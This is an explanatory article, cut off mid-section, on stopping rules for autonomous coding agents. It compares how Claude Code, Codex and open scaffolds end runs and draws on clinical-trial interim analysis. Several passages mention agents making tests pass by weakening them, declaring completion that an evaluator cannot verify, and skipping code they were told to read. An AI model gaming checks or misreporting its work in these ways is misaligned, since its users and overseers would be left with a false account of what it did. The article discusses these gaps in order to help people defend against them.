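# When autonomous coding agents should stop and return control to humans

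## How a coding agent runs and how a run can end

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and reading the results. It can run for hours without a person watching. Something must therefore determine when the run ends and control returns to a human: the model's own judgement, a test, a spending limit, a monitoring program, or a person who happens to check on the work. Stopping too early discards work that would have succeeded, while letting the agent run too long wastes money and can cause damage.

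A stopping rule is a rule, set in advance, for deciding from the evidence so far whether to continue the work. Medical statisticians have written such rules since at least the 1960s for clinical trials, where stopping at the wrong time can lead to deaths. Software developers began using them recently.

### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, explains the process in its documentation with a small example. A user reports failing tests in auth.ts, a file in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). Tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The agent has to produce a patch, or set of edits, that makes the tests pass.

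The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. Next it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally it writes a message telling the user that the bug is gone. The loop ends because that message contains no request for an action.

The model only produces text. The software around it, the scaffold, runs each command, adds the output to the history and sends the history back to the model for its next choice. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the scaffold a "harness". Since the history grows with every action, a long job eventually fills the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take in at once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scaffolds both deal with this by replacing older history with a summary. Anthropic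 warns that instructions from early in the conversation may not survive the summary, which is a reason not to rely on the opening prompt alone for a stopping rule. A limit that the scaffold enforces applies regardless of what remains in the context window.

A step is one model call and the action it triggers, so the auth.ts job took four steps, counting the closing message. A turn is a series of steps that normally ends with the agent returning control to the user. Companies use the word differently. Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" for a single step, whereas Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of actions. A run is everything the agent does on one task, over one turn or many. Research papers often call the record of a run a trajectory.

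### The ways a run can end

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from the Claude Code team, defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until it meets a stop condition. Six kinds of ending cover nearly all cases:

- The agent declares success, as in the auth.ts job, by writing a closing message.
- A check confirms success. A test suite or a second model examines the work whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends it back if the goal is not met.
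- A budget runs out. This is a cap on steps, tokens (the small units of text by which providers charge), time or money.
- The agent reports that it is blocked, perhaps because it lacks a password or cannot tell which of two behaviours the user wants.
- A monitor stops the run. The monitor may be a program, another model or a person whose job is to watch.
- The user interrupts.

Runs also crash, but nobody decides that.

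A declaration of success and a report of being blocked can look the same to the scaffold, because both are messages with no request for an action. Bolin notes that the message ending a turn may well be a question to the user. Unless the scaffold requires the model to give its reason for stopping in a fixed form, a person or another model has to read the message to find out which it is. A declaration of success is only the model's opinion of its own work. In the auth.ts job, the user has better evidence in the last test run, which is in the history.

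### Three grounds for stopping

A run can end for three reasons, regardless of who or what ends it. A success stop ends a run because the task is done, a futility stop because success has become unlikely, and a harm stop because continuing causes or risks damage. Variations on the auth.ts job show why evidence for one kind of stop does not justify another.

If the three tests pass after the edit, that is evidence about the current state of the code. The evidence is good if the tests cover what the user cares about, but much less reliable if the agent made them pass by weakening them. A success stop therefore needs a check on the finished work, preferably one the agent cannot alter.

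Suppose the tests fail because they call an outside service for which the agent has no password. The agent edits auth.ts, runs the tests, sees the same three failures and edits again, thirty times. The code at any one moment would show only that the job is unfinished, which is true of every run until its end. The trouble shows in the run's history, where the agent keeps repeating itself and the error message never changes. A futility stop is based on a forecast that further attempts will also fail.

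In the last variation, the agent discovers that old records in a shared database are causing the failures, and it prepares a command to delete them, which would make the tests pass. The current state of the work and the forecast both favour continuing, but the run should stop. That decision depends on what the command affects, who else relies on it and whether anyone can undo it, which test results don't show. This evidence also has to be available before the command runs, whereas a success or futility stop that comes a few steps late wastes only those steps.

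### A spent budget is not futility

A budget ends a run regardless of how well it is going. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two steps would have halted the auth.ts job after the agent had read the files and just before it made the edit that fixed them. *Termination Lag* (2026), which measured when agents first reach a correct patch and how long they continue afterwards, found that in each setting 1–4% of the runs that solved the problem went on to reach the step or context limit.

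Failing runs tend to be longer, so the number of steps helps somewhat in predicting failure. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that used only the step count. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 19.8% of the runs that would have failed. A step cap is therefore a poor futility rule and is better treated as a spending limit. The distinction matters most to the person who gets the work back, because it may make sense to raise the budget and resume a run that hit its limit, but continuing in the same way after a real futility stop would waste money.

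A run that will not succeed does not imply that the task is impossible. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives an agent six separate runs at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On tasks with mixed results, a new run can succeed where the current one will not. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens before it settles a score, because a failure at the token limit may be weak evidence about the model's ability.

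### Three kinds of error

A false stop, also called a false abort, false kill or false alarm, is a futility stop that ends a run that would have succeeded. A false completion is a success stop made when the task is not done. A missed stop occurs when a run is allowed to continue and then fails or does damage.

For any given monitor, fewer missed stops generally mean more false stops. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate, from the bug report and the agent's recent steps, whether a run would fail. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent's model. Their results at five threshold settings show how false stops increase as the monitor catches more failing runs.

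| Share of succeeding runs stopped (target) | Share of failing runs stopped | Share of stops that were right | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 69.7% | 28.0% |
| 15% | 58.1% | 66.4% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 44.9% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 49.0% |

The agent solved 66.6% of its tasks when left alone, so about 666 of 1,000 runs would succeed and 334 would fail. At the cautious setting, the monitor stops roughly 33 of the runs that would succeed and 102 of those that would fail, and the other 232 failures run to the end. At the loosest setting, it stops about 228 of the failing runs but also about 167 of the successful ones. Unless something restarts those runs, a quarter of the agent's successes are lost. Better evidence can reduce both errors together. At the same 5% rate of false stops, this monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs, while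 step count alone caught 19.8%. Once the monitor is built, though, its operator can only choose among the settings in the table.

Stopping on success involves a similar tradeoff. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) followed runs in SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, past the point when the agent's own tests first passed. After that point, 24 incorrect patches became correct and 3 correct ones broke. Stopping at the first pass would have preserved the 3 correct patches but left the 24 incorrect ones marked as complete. A rule that waited for two passes cut the cost by 54.2% and reduced the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points. Waiting for four passes of the same patch cut the cost by only 32–35%, but reduced the share solved by just 0–0.6 points. Waiting still adds many steps. In the main settings of *Termination Lag*, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a solved run came after the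 first correct patch, and later edits sometimes broke the fix.

A monitor meant to prevent harm has to balance missed stops against needless ones. If it halts every deletion, it will catch a disastrous one, but it will also halt many deletions of temporary files, and each halt leaves the agent idle until a person answers. How many needless halts to accept depends on what the agent can access. Almost any missed stop is tolerable when the agent is working on a throwaway copy of a repository, but very few are when it has access to a company's live database.

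### Why longer tasks raise the stakes

The length of task that agents can complete has grown quickly. METR measures this with a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a one in two chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as the human time increases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,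 whose title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

People often misread these horizons, which measure a task's difficulty by the hours a human would need. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The exact values are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and concluded that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23.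 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend's direction and pace look reliable.

By definition, an agent fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. A user who assigns the longest jobs an agent can plausibly do will therefore start many runs that fail. Each run takes more steps and costs more than runs did a year ago, and gives the agent more opportunity to do something regrettable before anyone looks. Success is also harder to recognise on some of these jobs. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. No test suite would have caught that, so ending such a run as a success requires a person, or at least a much better judge than passing tests.

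### The clinical trial as a comparison

A clinical trial usually compares patients who receive a new treatment with patients who receive a placebo or the existing care. Patients join over months or years, so the results accumulate slowly, and the investigators plan in advance to analyze them before the trial is complete. This interim analysis can lead them to stop early because the treatment clearly works, because the trial no longer has a realistic chance of showing a benefit, or because patients are being harmed. MADIT II, a trial of implanted defibrillators in people with heart disease, ended early, after 1,232 patients had joined, when an interim analysis showed 31% fewer deaths in the defibrillator group. Statisticians set the boundary for stopping beforehand because repeated analyses raise the chance of stopping wrongly. An independent data monitoring committee sees the interim results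 and can advise stopping. The reasons for stopping a trial closely match those for stopping a coding agent, but the evidence differs because a trial pools the outcomes of many patients to judge one treatment, whereas an agent's run is a single case whose outcome nobody knows until it ends.

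## What current coding tools do to end a run

An agent's turn usually ends when it sends a message that requests no action. On a long job, this can happen too early. For example, the agent might fix one of ten failing modules, report the fix and wait for a reply. OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a command, /goal, that lets the user set a condition and has the scaffold start another turn whenever the agent stops before meeting it. OpenAI's version appeared at the end of April 2026. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) calls it OpenAI's take on the "Ralph loop", an older technique in which a script gives an agent the same prompt repeatedly until the work is done.

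Tools differ a good deal in what stops a run once the usual ending is gone. Some limits that look firm are actually requests to a model.

### Claude Code: a second model reads the conversation

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* uses the example of a user who wants all the tests in the folder test/auth to pass and the lint step (an automatic check for style and simple mistakes) to be clean. Typing this after /goal starts a turn at once, with the condition as the instruction. "Turn" has its longer sense here. When the turn ends, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which is Haiku by default for users of Anthropic's own API. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason:

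- **Not yet met.** Claude Code starts another turn and passes the reason to the agent as guidance.
- **Met.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed, along with the reason.

"Impossible" is a futility verdict that applies only when the condition can never be satisfied, for instance because the tests call a service that no longer exists. Most failing runs have conditions that could be satisfied. METR's repeated runs showed that an achievable condition doesn't keep a run from failing. None of the three verdicts indicates that the current attempt will probably fail.

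The evaluator cannot run commands or open files. It can judge only what the agent has brought into the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. Test results qualify because they appear in the conversation. However, if the agent edits the code after running the tests and then writes a confident summary, the evaluator has only an outdated result and that summary to judge by. Weakened tests are a similar problem, since they pass like any others. Anthropic suggests that a condition meant to hold up over many turns include a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraint that matters, such as leaving other test files unchanged. The condition can be up to 4,000 characters long. Naming a file that contains a longer specification would not get around this limit, because the evaluator would see the specification only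 if the agent had read it into the conversation.

A user who wants to check the code itself can write a Stop hook, which Claude Code runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. The hook can be a prompt for a model, and /goal is a ready-made prompt hook that lasts for one session. The hook can also be a script that runs the test suite and lets the agent stop only if the suite passes. A script doesn't rely on a model's judgment, but its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

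### Which of Claude Code's limits are real

In *Loop engineering*, Anthropic says that a /goal loop ends when the agent achieves the goal or reaches a maximum number of turns. Its example is a target score for a web page with the words "stop after 5 tries" added. According to the documentation, those words are part of the condition. The agent reports its progress against them each turn, and the evaluator decides from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. Claude Code counts the evaluated turns and displays the number, but Anthropic doesn't say that the program compares that number with the user's limit and halts.

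This will probably work most of the time, since counting to five is easy. It is less dependable on long runs, which need a limit most, because after a hundred turns the scaffold may have replaced the early ones with a summary, and the count then depends on the agent having kept it correctly. If the user closes and later resumes the session, Claude Code restores the condition but resets the turn count, timer and token baseline to zero. Users who want a cap that the program enforces have to use something other than /goal. Claude Code's non-interactive mode has the command-line options `--max-turns` and `--max-budget-usd`, which limit steps and dollars.

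As of late November 2026, the program itself stopped or suspended a goal in the following cases:

- The agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. Claude Code prints a warning and returns control, with the goal still set.
- A turn fails on an error that only the user can fix. There are four of these: a failed login, an empty credit balance, a conversation too long for the context window even after summarising, and a model that is unavailable. Claude Code clears the goal.
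- A turn fails on something that tends to pass, such as an overloaded server. Claude Code tries again up to three times and then pauses the goal.
- A turn fails on something a retry would only repeat, such as a rate limit. Claude Code pauses the goal straight away.
- A command left running in the background keeps the goal waiting. After 30 minutes Claude Code asks the agent to look at the command and to fix or stop it if it is stuck. The next check comes an hour later and the rest at two-hour intervals. If the session is otherwise idle, Claude Code starts at most three such checks before it waits for the user.

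The last limit is recent. Before version 2.1.246 Claude Code could go on starting idle checks indefinitely.

These rules detect when an agent has stopped working or cannot work, but not when it keeps working without making progress. In the auth.ts run with the missing password, the agent uses tools in every turn and the server responds normally, so none of the five rules applies. The evaluator might judge the condition impossible, but if it keeps returning "not yet met", the run continues until the user steps in or the credit runs out.

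### Codex: the working model audits itself

Codex has no second model in this position. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and the agent doing the work decides whether it has met them. OpenAI does restrict what that agent can declare. Codex is open source, so outsiders have been able to read how this works. An article on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, reproduces the prompts and tool descriptions, and 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, goes through the surrounding code. A goal is always in one of six states:

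- **Active.** Codex keeps starting turns. The user sets the goal, or the model does so at the user's explicit request.
- **Paused.** The user has suspended the goal and can resume it.
- **Blocked.** The model has reported that it cannot get further without help.
- **Budget-limited.** The program has counted as many tokens as the user allowed.
- **Usage-limited.** The run has hit a usage limit outside the goal, and the program has stopped it.
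- **Complete.** The model has declared the goal achieved.

In Codex, the model can mark a goal only as "complete" or "blocked". It cannot pause or resume a goal, or declare that the budget has run out. The user can edit or clear the goal at any time, and a user's message takes precedence over the next automatic turn. Shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, thinks this division of control matters because a long task becomes unsafe if the model can rewrite the terms of its own task. Codex also stores the objective in a database and reinserts it at the start of each automatic turn, so it isn't lost when the conversation is summarized.

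OpenAI's prompt requires the model to audit its work before declaring a goal complete. The model must treat completion as unproven, break the objective into specific requirements, and find evidence for each in the current files, command output or test results. Passing tests count only if they cover the requirement in question. The model may not shrink the goal to fit what it has already done. It must treat uncertain evidence as failure, and finding no obvious remaining work is not enough to prove completion.

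Codex's auditor can open the files and rerun the tests, but it is judging its own work. Claude Code's evaluator did not do the work, but it sees only what the agent shows it. The wording of the prompts cannot establish how often either is right when it reports success. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) gives some reason for caution. The security company worked with OpenAI to look for bugs in widely used open-source software such as curl and the Rust compiler. Its engineers noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when explicitly asked to read everything, so they wrote a tool that records which lines the agent has read instead of relying on its account. When Codex drafts a goal, they also ask it to list the ways a model could satisfy the wording without doing the work, and to close those gaps before the run starts.

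### When Codex may give up

OpenAI added the "blocked" state after launch. *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku, 2026) describes the April design, which had only four states and let the model declare only success. An agent that lacked a password had no official way to end the goal and report that it needed one.

Under the current rule, the model may declare a goal blocked only if the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns and the model can make no meaningful progress without the user or some outside change. It may not do so merely because the work is hard, slow or uncertain, or would benefit from clarification. If the user resumes a blocked goal, the count restarts from one.

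In the auth.ts run, the agent would encounter the missing password in its first turn, look for a way around it in the second and third, and then report it. The two extra turns help prevent false stops, which seems worthwhile because agents do sometimes find another route. But the rule only counts consecutive turns blocked by "the same obstacle", so a run that fails for a new reason every turn never reaches three in a row, however poor its prospects. Like "impossible" in Claude Code, the verdict covers obstacles that the agent can name but not attempts that are simply going badly.

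The rule is also an instruction that the model has to apply to itself. In the text on CSDN, it appears in the tool's description and in the prompt. 60ke built a small simulation that rejects a declaration of "blocked" in the first or second turn, but that check is part of the simulation.

Codex may have a further safeguard. Shi and 60ke both say it holds back the next automatic turn if the last one produced only talk, which would stop an agent from endlessly announcing that it is about to continue. The April design had an explicit switch for this. However, the CSDN article reports a comment in the code describing the behaviour but no obvious separate mechanism behind it, and recommends treating it as the developers' intention.

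### When the tokens run out

A Codex goal has a token budget only if someone sets one. Codex updates its count of tokens used whenever a tool finishes and at the end of each turn. When the count reaches the budget, Codex marks the goal budget-limited and sends the model a message telling it to start no substantial new work, summarise the progress, list any remaining work or obstacles, and leave the user with a clear next step. The model may still declare the goal complete, but only if it is. Shi gives the example of a goal to bring a web shop's checkout time below 120 milliseconds. If the agent cuts the time from 180 to 130 and then runs out of tokens, it has made useful progress but has not met the goal.

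The program therefore guarantees that no new turn begins, while the current turn ends when the model complies with the request to wrap up. Some overshoot of the budget is normal. In 60ke's simulation, a 5,000-token budget took effect at 5,600 tokens. The count also excludes cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and usually charges less for. Every step resends the history, so cached input can be a large part of what an agent consumes, and a 200,000-token budget does not translate directly into a maximum bill.

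OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes /goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor" and says that Codex stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition. Leaving a run unmonitored is sound if the goal has a good test and a token budget. Without the budget, little except the model's own judgement and the limits on the user's account will end a run that has no clear finish.

### Limits and loop detection in open scaffolds

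Research scaffolds usually take the opposite approach, with firm caps and little judgement. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small open-source agent from the team behind SWE-agent, ends a run when the model issues a command to submit its work. Otherwise it stops at a spending or step limit, with no check for whether continuing is futile. In late 2025 the default was $3 per run with no limit on steps, and the configuration for SWE-bench added a cap of 250 steps. The program checks both limits before every call to the model, so they apply regardless of the model's assessment of its progress.

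OpenHands, a larger open-source platform for coding agents, had a default limit of 500 steps on the same date. It also had a stuck detector, which compared the agent's recent actions and results and stopped the run if the agent repeated the same action with the same result four times, repeated an action that produced an error three times, sent three messages in a row without doing anything, or alternated between the same two actions for six steps. Defaults like these change often, so anyone relying on them should check the installed version.

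The detector needs no model and uses almost no compute. Its false stops should be rare, because an agent seldom has a good reason to do exactly the same thing four times. One exception is an agent that repeatedly checks the status of a slow job. The larger drawback is that the detector catches little, because an agent can be stuck without repeating itself exactly. In the auth.ts run, the agent makes a different change before each test run, so no action repeats immediately and no pair of actions alternates. Thirty useless attempts can pass without triggering the detector.

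Frameworks for general-purpose agents are adopting the same vocabulary as Codex. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, a goal can be active, paused, blocked, budget-limited, usage-limited or complete. The user sets the token budget, and resuming a budget-limited goal restarts work on the same objective. But the terms do not always mean the same thing in different tools. The coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, treats a blocked goal as unfinished work it can still act on, and sets aside only paused goals. Users moving between tools therefore cannot assume that a blocked goal has stopped using tokens.

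### The tools side by side

Both companies deal with harm one action at a time, not through the /goal verdicts. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox, a restricted environment that typically confines the agent to the current project, with network access off by default, and a policy for when the agent must ask before acting. Codex can also use an automatic reviewer to refuse actions. *Slash commands in Codex CLI* explains that a user who disagrees with a refusal can let the agent retry that action once. Claude Code in Manual mode asks before any action that the user's settings do not already allow. An unattended /goal run would stall at such a prompt until someone answered it, so Anthropic recommends auto mode, which removes the individual prompts, for these runs.

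| | Claude Code /goal (Nov 2026) | Codex /goal (2026) | mini-SWE-agent (late 2025) | OpenHands (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges completion** | A second, smaller model that reads the conversation | The working model, after an audit | The working model, by submitting | The working model, by declaring that it has finished |
| **Futility verdict** | "Impossible" | "Blocked", after three turns with the same obstacle | None | "Stuck", on repeated actions |
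| **Hard caps** | None on turns or tokens within /goal; stops after several turns without tool use and on certain errors | Token budget, if someone sets one; account usage limits | $3 per run; 250 steps on SWE-bench | 500 steps |
| **What triggers a harm stop** | An action that the settings do not allow | The sandbox, the approval policy or the automatic reviewer | The user refuses a command, in interactive use | The user refuses an action, if confirmation is switched on |
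| **What the user gets back** | The conversation, the verdict and its reason | A final report with token use, or a summary and next step at the budget | The submitted patch, or a limit message and the record of the run | The conversation and a status such as finished or stuck |

What the table leaves out is the condition of the code when a run hits a limit, which may be halfway through an edit.

### The case for a fixed budget, and the case against

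A budget can end a run without anyone judging how the work is going. The program only compares a count with a limit, so a confident summary from the agent doesn't affect it, and it works immediately, even on a new kind of task. It also covers cases where no check for completion could help. Trail of Bits saw that one of the worst goals was simply "find bugs in" a named project. Codex had no way to tell when it was done, so it kept going, reported bugs with no practical consequences and wasted tokens. The same engineers treat "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and write their goals so that the agent continues. That makes sense for code that experts have already searched many times, but it discards the main sign that the search is futile, so a budget or a person has to end it.

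The objection to budgets is that they treat every run alike. Suppose a user starts two runs, each capped at 100 steps. In the first, the agent is moving a large module to a new interface and would finish correctly at step 130. The second is the auth.ts job with the missing password, which could not succeed after step 20. The cap halts both at step 100. Together they use 200 steps, including 80 wasted on the second run after step 20, and the user has no finished work.

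Changing the cap does not solve the problem. With a cap of 150, the first run succeeds at step 130 and the second uses all 150, for a total of 280 steps and one success. With a cap of 30, the second run wastes only 10 steps, but the first is stopped 100 steps before it would succeed. Any cap high enough to let the first run finish also allows the second at least 130 steps. A rule that could tell the two apart would stop the second at step 20 and let the first finish, for a total of 150 steps.

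Hitting the cap is less serious if the user can resume the run. The migration needs only another 30 steps, so if the files are intact, the cap has caused some delay and taken up a few minutes of the user's attention. But the user, who was not watching, then has to decide which of the two stopped runs is worth more money. This is the futility question again, and the step count doesn't help answer it because both runs reached step 100.

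Enforcing a cap requires no forecast, but choosing a good one depends on how long successful runs on similar tasks take. Suppose a solved task is worth $50 to the user and ten more steps cost $1. Extending the cap by ten steps pays for itself if more than 2% of the runs still going at that point would succeed within those steps. Past runs can provide this percentage if enough of them continued beyond the current cap. The percentage usually falls as the cap rises, because successful runs finish and drop out, leaving a larger share of runs that are unlikely to succeed. Users could also ask the agent how much it expects to spend, but the answer is only as good as the agent's forecasts.

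Clinical trials also have a limit, the planned number of patients, which statisticians calculate beforehand from the smallest benefit worth detecting and the risk they will accept of missing it. When the trial reaches that number, the investigators analyze the results and get an answer, even if it is that they found no benefit. An agent that reaches step 100 has no comparable answer, because the limit was based on what the user was willing to pay, not on how much work the task needed. The practice that does carry over from trials is choosing the maximum in advance, using earlier data, and not raising it partway through because success feels close.

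A budget is still worth having alongside a futility rule. At its most cautious setting, Wang and colleagues' monitor missed most of the failing runs, which would have continued until the agent gave up or reached a cap.

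## How repeated checks raise the chance of a wrong stop

A fixed budget can stop a run without evidence about how it is going. Any other stopping rule tests evidence as it arrives, and each test is another chance to stop wrongly. Medical statisticians have calculated the size of this effect and developed corrections for it, but the usual corrections assume a handful of planned checks. A program that monitors a coding agent can check after every step of a run whose length is unknown in advance.

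### Why a second look raises the error rate

Suppose investigators are testing a drug that does nothing. The patients who take it will still do slightly better or worse than the placebo group, by luck. To judge whether the difference is more than luck, the investigators divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference in a sample that large. The result is called z. If the drug does nothing, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so investigators conventionally call a result outside that range statistically significant. Finding a significant effect where none exists is a type I error, or false positive. If the investigators test only once, at the end of the trial, the type I error rate stays at 5%.

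Now suppose the investigators also test halfway through, and stop if the result is significant. Out of 1,000 trials of useless drugs, about 50 stop at the halfway test. About 33 of the remaining 950 then reach significance at the end, which brings the error rate to 8.3%. It stays below 10% because the final test reuses the first half of the data, so the two tests tend to agree. The figures below assume equally spaced looks. They come from *Lecture 4* (2023) of a University of Washington course on clinical trials, except those for 50 or more looks, which come from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978).

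| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Spacing the looks unevenly can raise the error rate further. If the first look comes after 10 patients and the second after 10,000, the two tests share almost no data, and the error rate for two looks rises to 9.75%.

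Ciolino, Kaizer and Balmert Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two treatments that each worked for 30% of patients. After 143 patients per group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other had 29. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments are equally good, was 0.042. The difference had not been significant at 142 patients per group. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but the sample was much larger and the p-value was 0.212. Investigators who stopped at 143 patients per group would have reported an 11-percentage-point advantage for one of two equally effective treatments.

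A survey of 40 cancer trials gave Pocock reason to think that real trials ran this risk. In 33 of them, the investigators had looked at results while the trial was in progress, usually every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock suggested that anyone planning up to ten looks should require significance at the 1% level instead of 5%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had already calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

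### Three ways to set the boundary

A boundary is the value that z must reach at a given look for the trial to stop. Many sets of boundaries give an overall error rate of 5%, but they divide that 5% differently between early and late looks. A look's timing is usually measured by the information fraction, the share of the trial's planned evidence collected so far. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) defines this fraction through the precision of the estimated effect. In practice, it is roughly the number of patients so far divided by the number planned or, in a trial that measures survival, the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected.

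The table shows the best-known boundaries for a trial with four equally spaced looks, the last of them the final analysis.

| | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pocock** | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| **Haybittle–Peto** | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.96 |
| **O'Brien–Fleming** | 4.05 | 2.86 | 2.34 | 2.02 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. It is simple and makes early stopping fairly easy, but a trial that reaches its final analysis with z at 2.2 fails, even though the same result would have been significant without the earlier looks. Pocock's paper gives the example of a lymphoma trial with five looks, in which tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The final p-value was below 0.05 but above the 0.0158 threshold for five looks, so Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". According to the University of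 Washington lecture, Pocock later recommended against the procedure.

Haybittle–Peto uses a high threshold at every interim look and nearly the ordinary threshold at the final one. Because of this sudden drop, a trial with z at 2.8 on the third look has to continue, but it succeeds if z falls to 2.1 by the final look, even though the evidence has weakened.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary sets the z value needed to stop at each look in proportion to one over the square root of the look's number. This means the new treatment needs the same lead in successes at every look. If it needs 40 more successes than the old treatment to win at the end of the trial, it also needs 40 more at the first look, when only a quarter of the patients have results. If the boundary fell any more steeply, the required lead would shrink as the trial went on.

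### Spending the error allowance

All three boundaries assume that the investigators fix the number of looks beforehand, and the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming versions also assume equal spacing, but real committees meet when their members are free. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe this problem in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 heart-attack patients either the drug propranolol or a placebo. Its monitoring committee had scheduled seven meetings and adopted the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth meeting, z was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and after long discussion the committee stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the meetings had not been equally spaced, and asked what would have happened if the committee had decided to add one.

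*Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) introduced the solution, alpha spending. Alpha is the type I error rate the investigators will accept. They fix a function, rather than the boundaries themselves, that gives how much alpha the trial may have used by each information fraction, from none at the start to all of it at the end. At each look, the statistician calculates the boundary from the newly available alpha.

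The most popular function approximates O'Brien–Fleming. Of the 2.5% allowed for a false finding of benefit, the amount used by information fraction t is 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)], where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The other 2.5% covers false findings in the opposite direction. The lecture applies this function to a trial with four equally spaced looks. In its sample-size example, a trial needs 168 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 14.

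| Patients per group | z needed | Alpha spent so far, both directions | Smallest difference that stops the trial | Chance of stopping here if the true difference is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4.33 | 0.0015% | 13.2 points | 0.3% |
| 84 | 2.96 | 0.3% | 6.4 points | 25.4% |
| 126 | 2.36 | 1.9% | 4.2 points | 42.7% |
| 168 | 2.01 | 5% | 3.1 points | 21.5% |

If the treatment did nothing, z would pass the first boundary, 4.33, in either direction 0.0015% of the time. The statistician then chooses the second boundary so that the chance of crossing at either of the first two looks is 0.3%, and sets the later boundaries the same way. These boundaries differ slightly from the original O'Brien–Fleming ones because the function only approximates them.

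If the committee meets at a different time than planned, the statistician enters the actual fraction of the planned information into the spending function. *Spending functions*, a chapter in the gsDesign software manual, works through a trial that planned five looks but held the third late, at 575 patients instead of 529, and skipped the fourth. The third boundary drops from 2.69 to 2.59 because more data had been collected, and the final one drops from 2.03 to 2.01 because skipping a look left some of the allowed false-positive rate unused.

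A committee could try to exploit this freedom by meeting more often once the results approach the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that with the common spending functions, even more than doubling the frequency of meetings has very little effect on the error rate. With a badly chosen function, a committee trying as hard as possible to abuse it could double the error rate.

### Why early stops need stronger evidence

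Pocock's flat boundary keeps the error rate at 5% with the same threshold at every check, so that goal alone doesn't require a higher threshold early on. The case for one depends on the characteristics of early data and on how the early threshold affects later checks.

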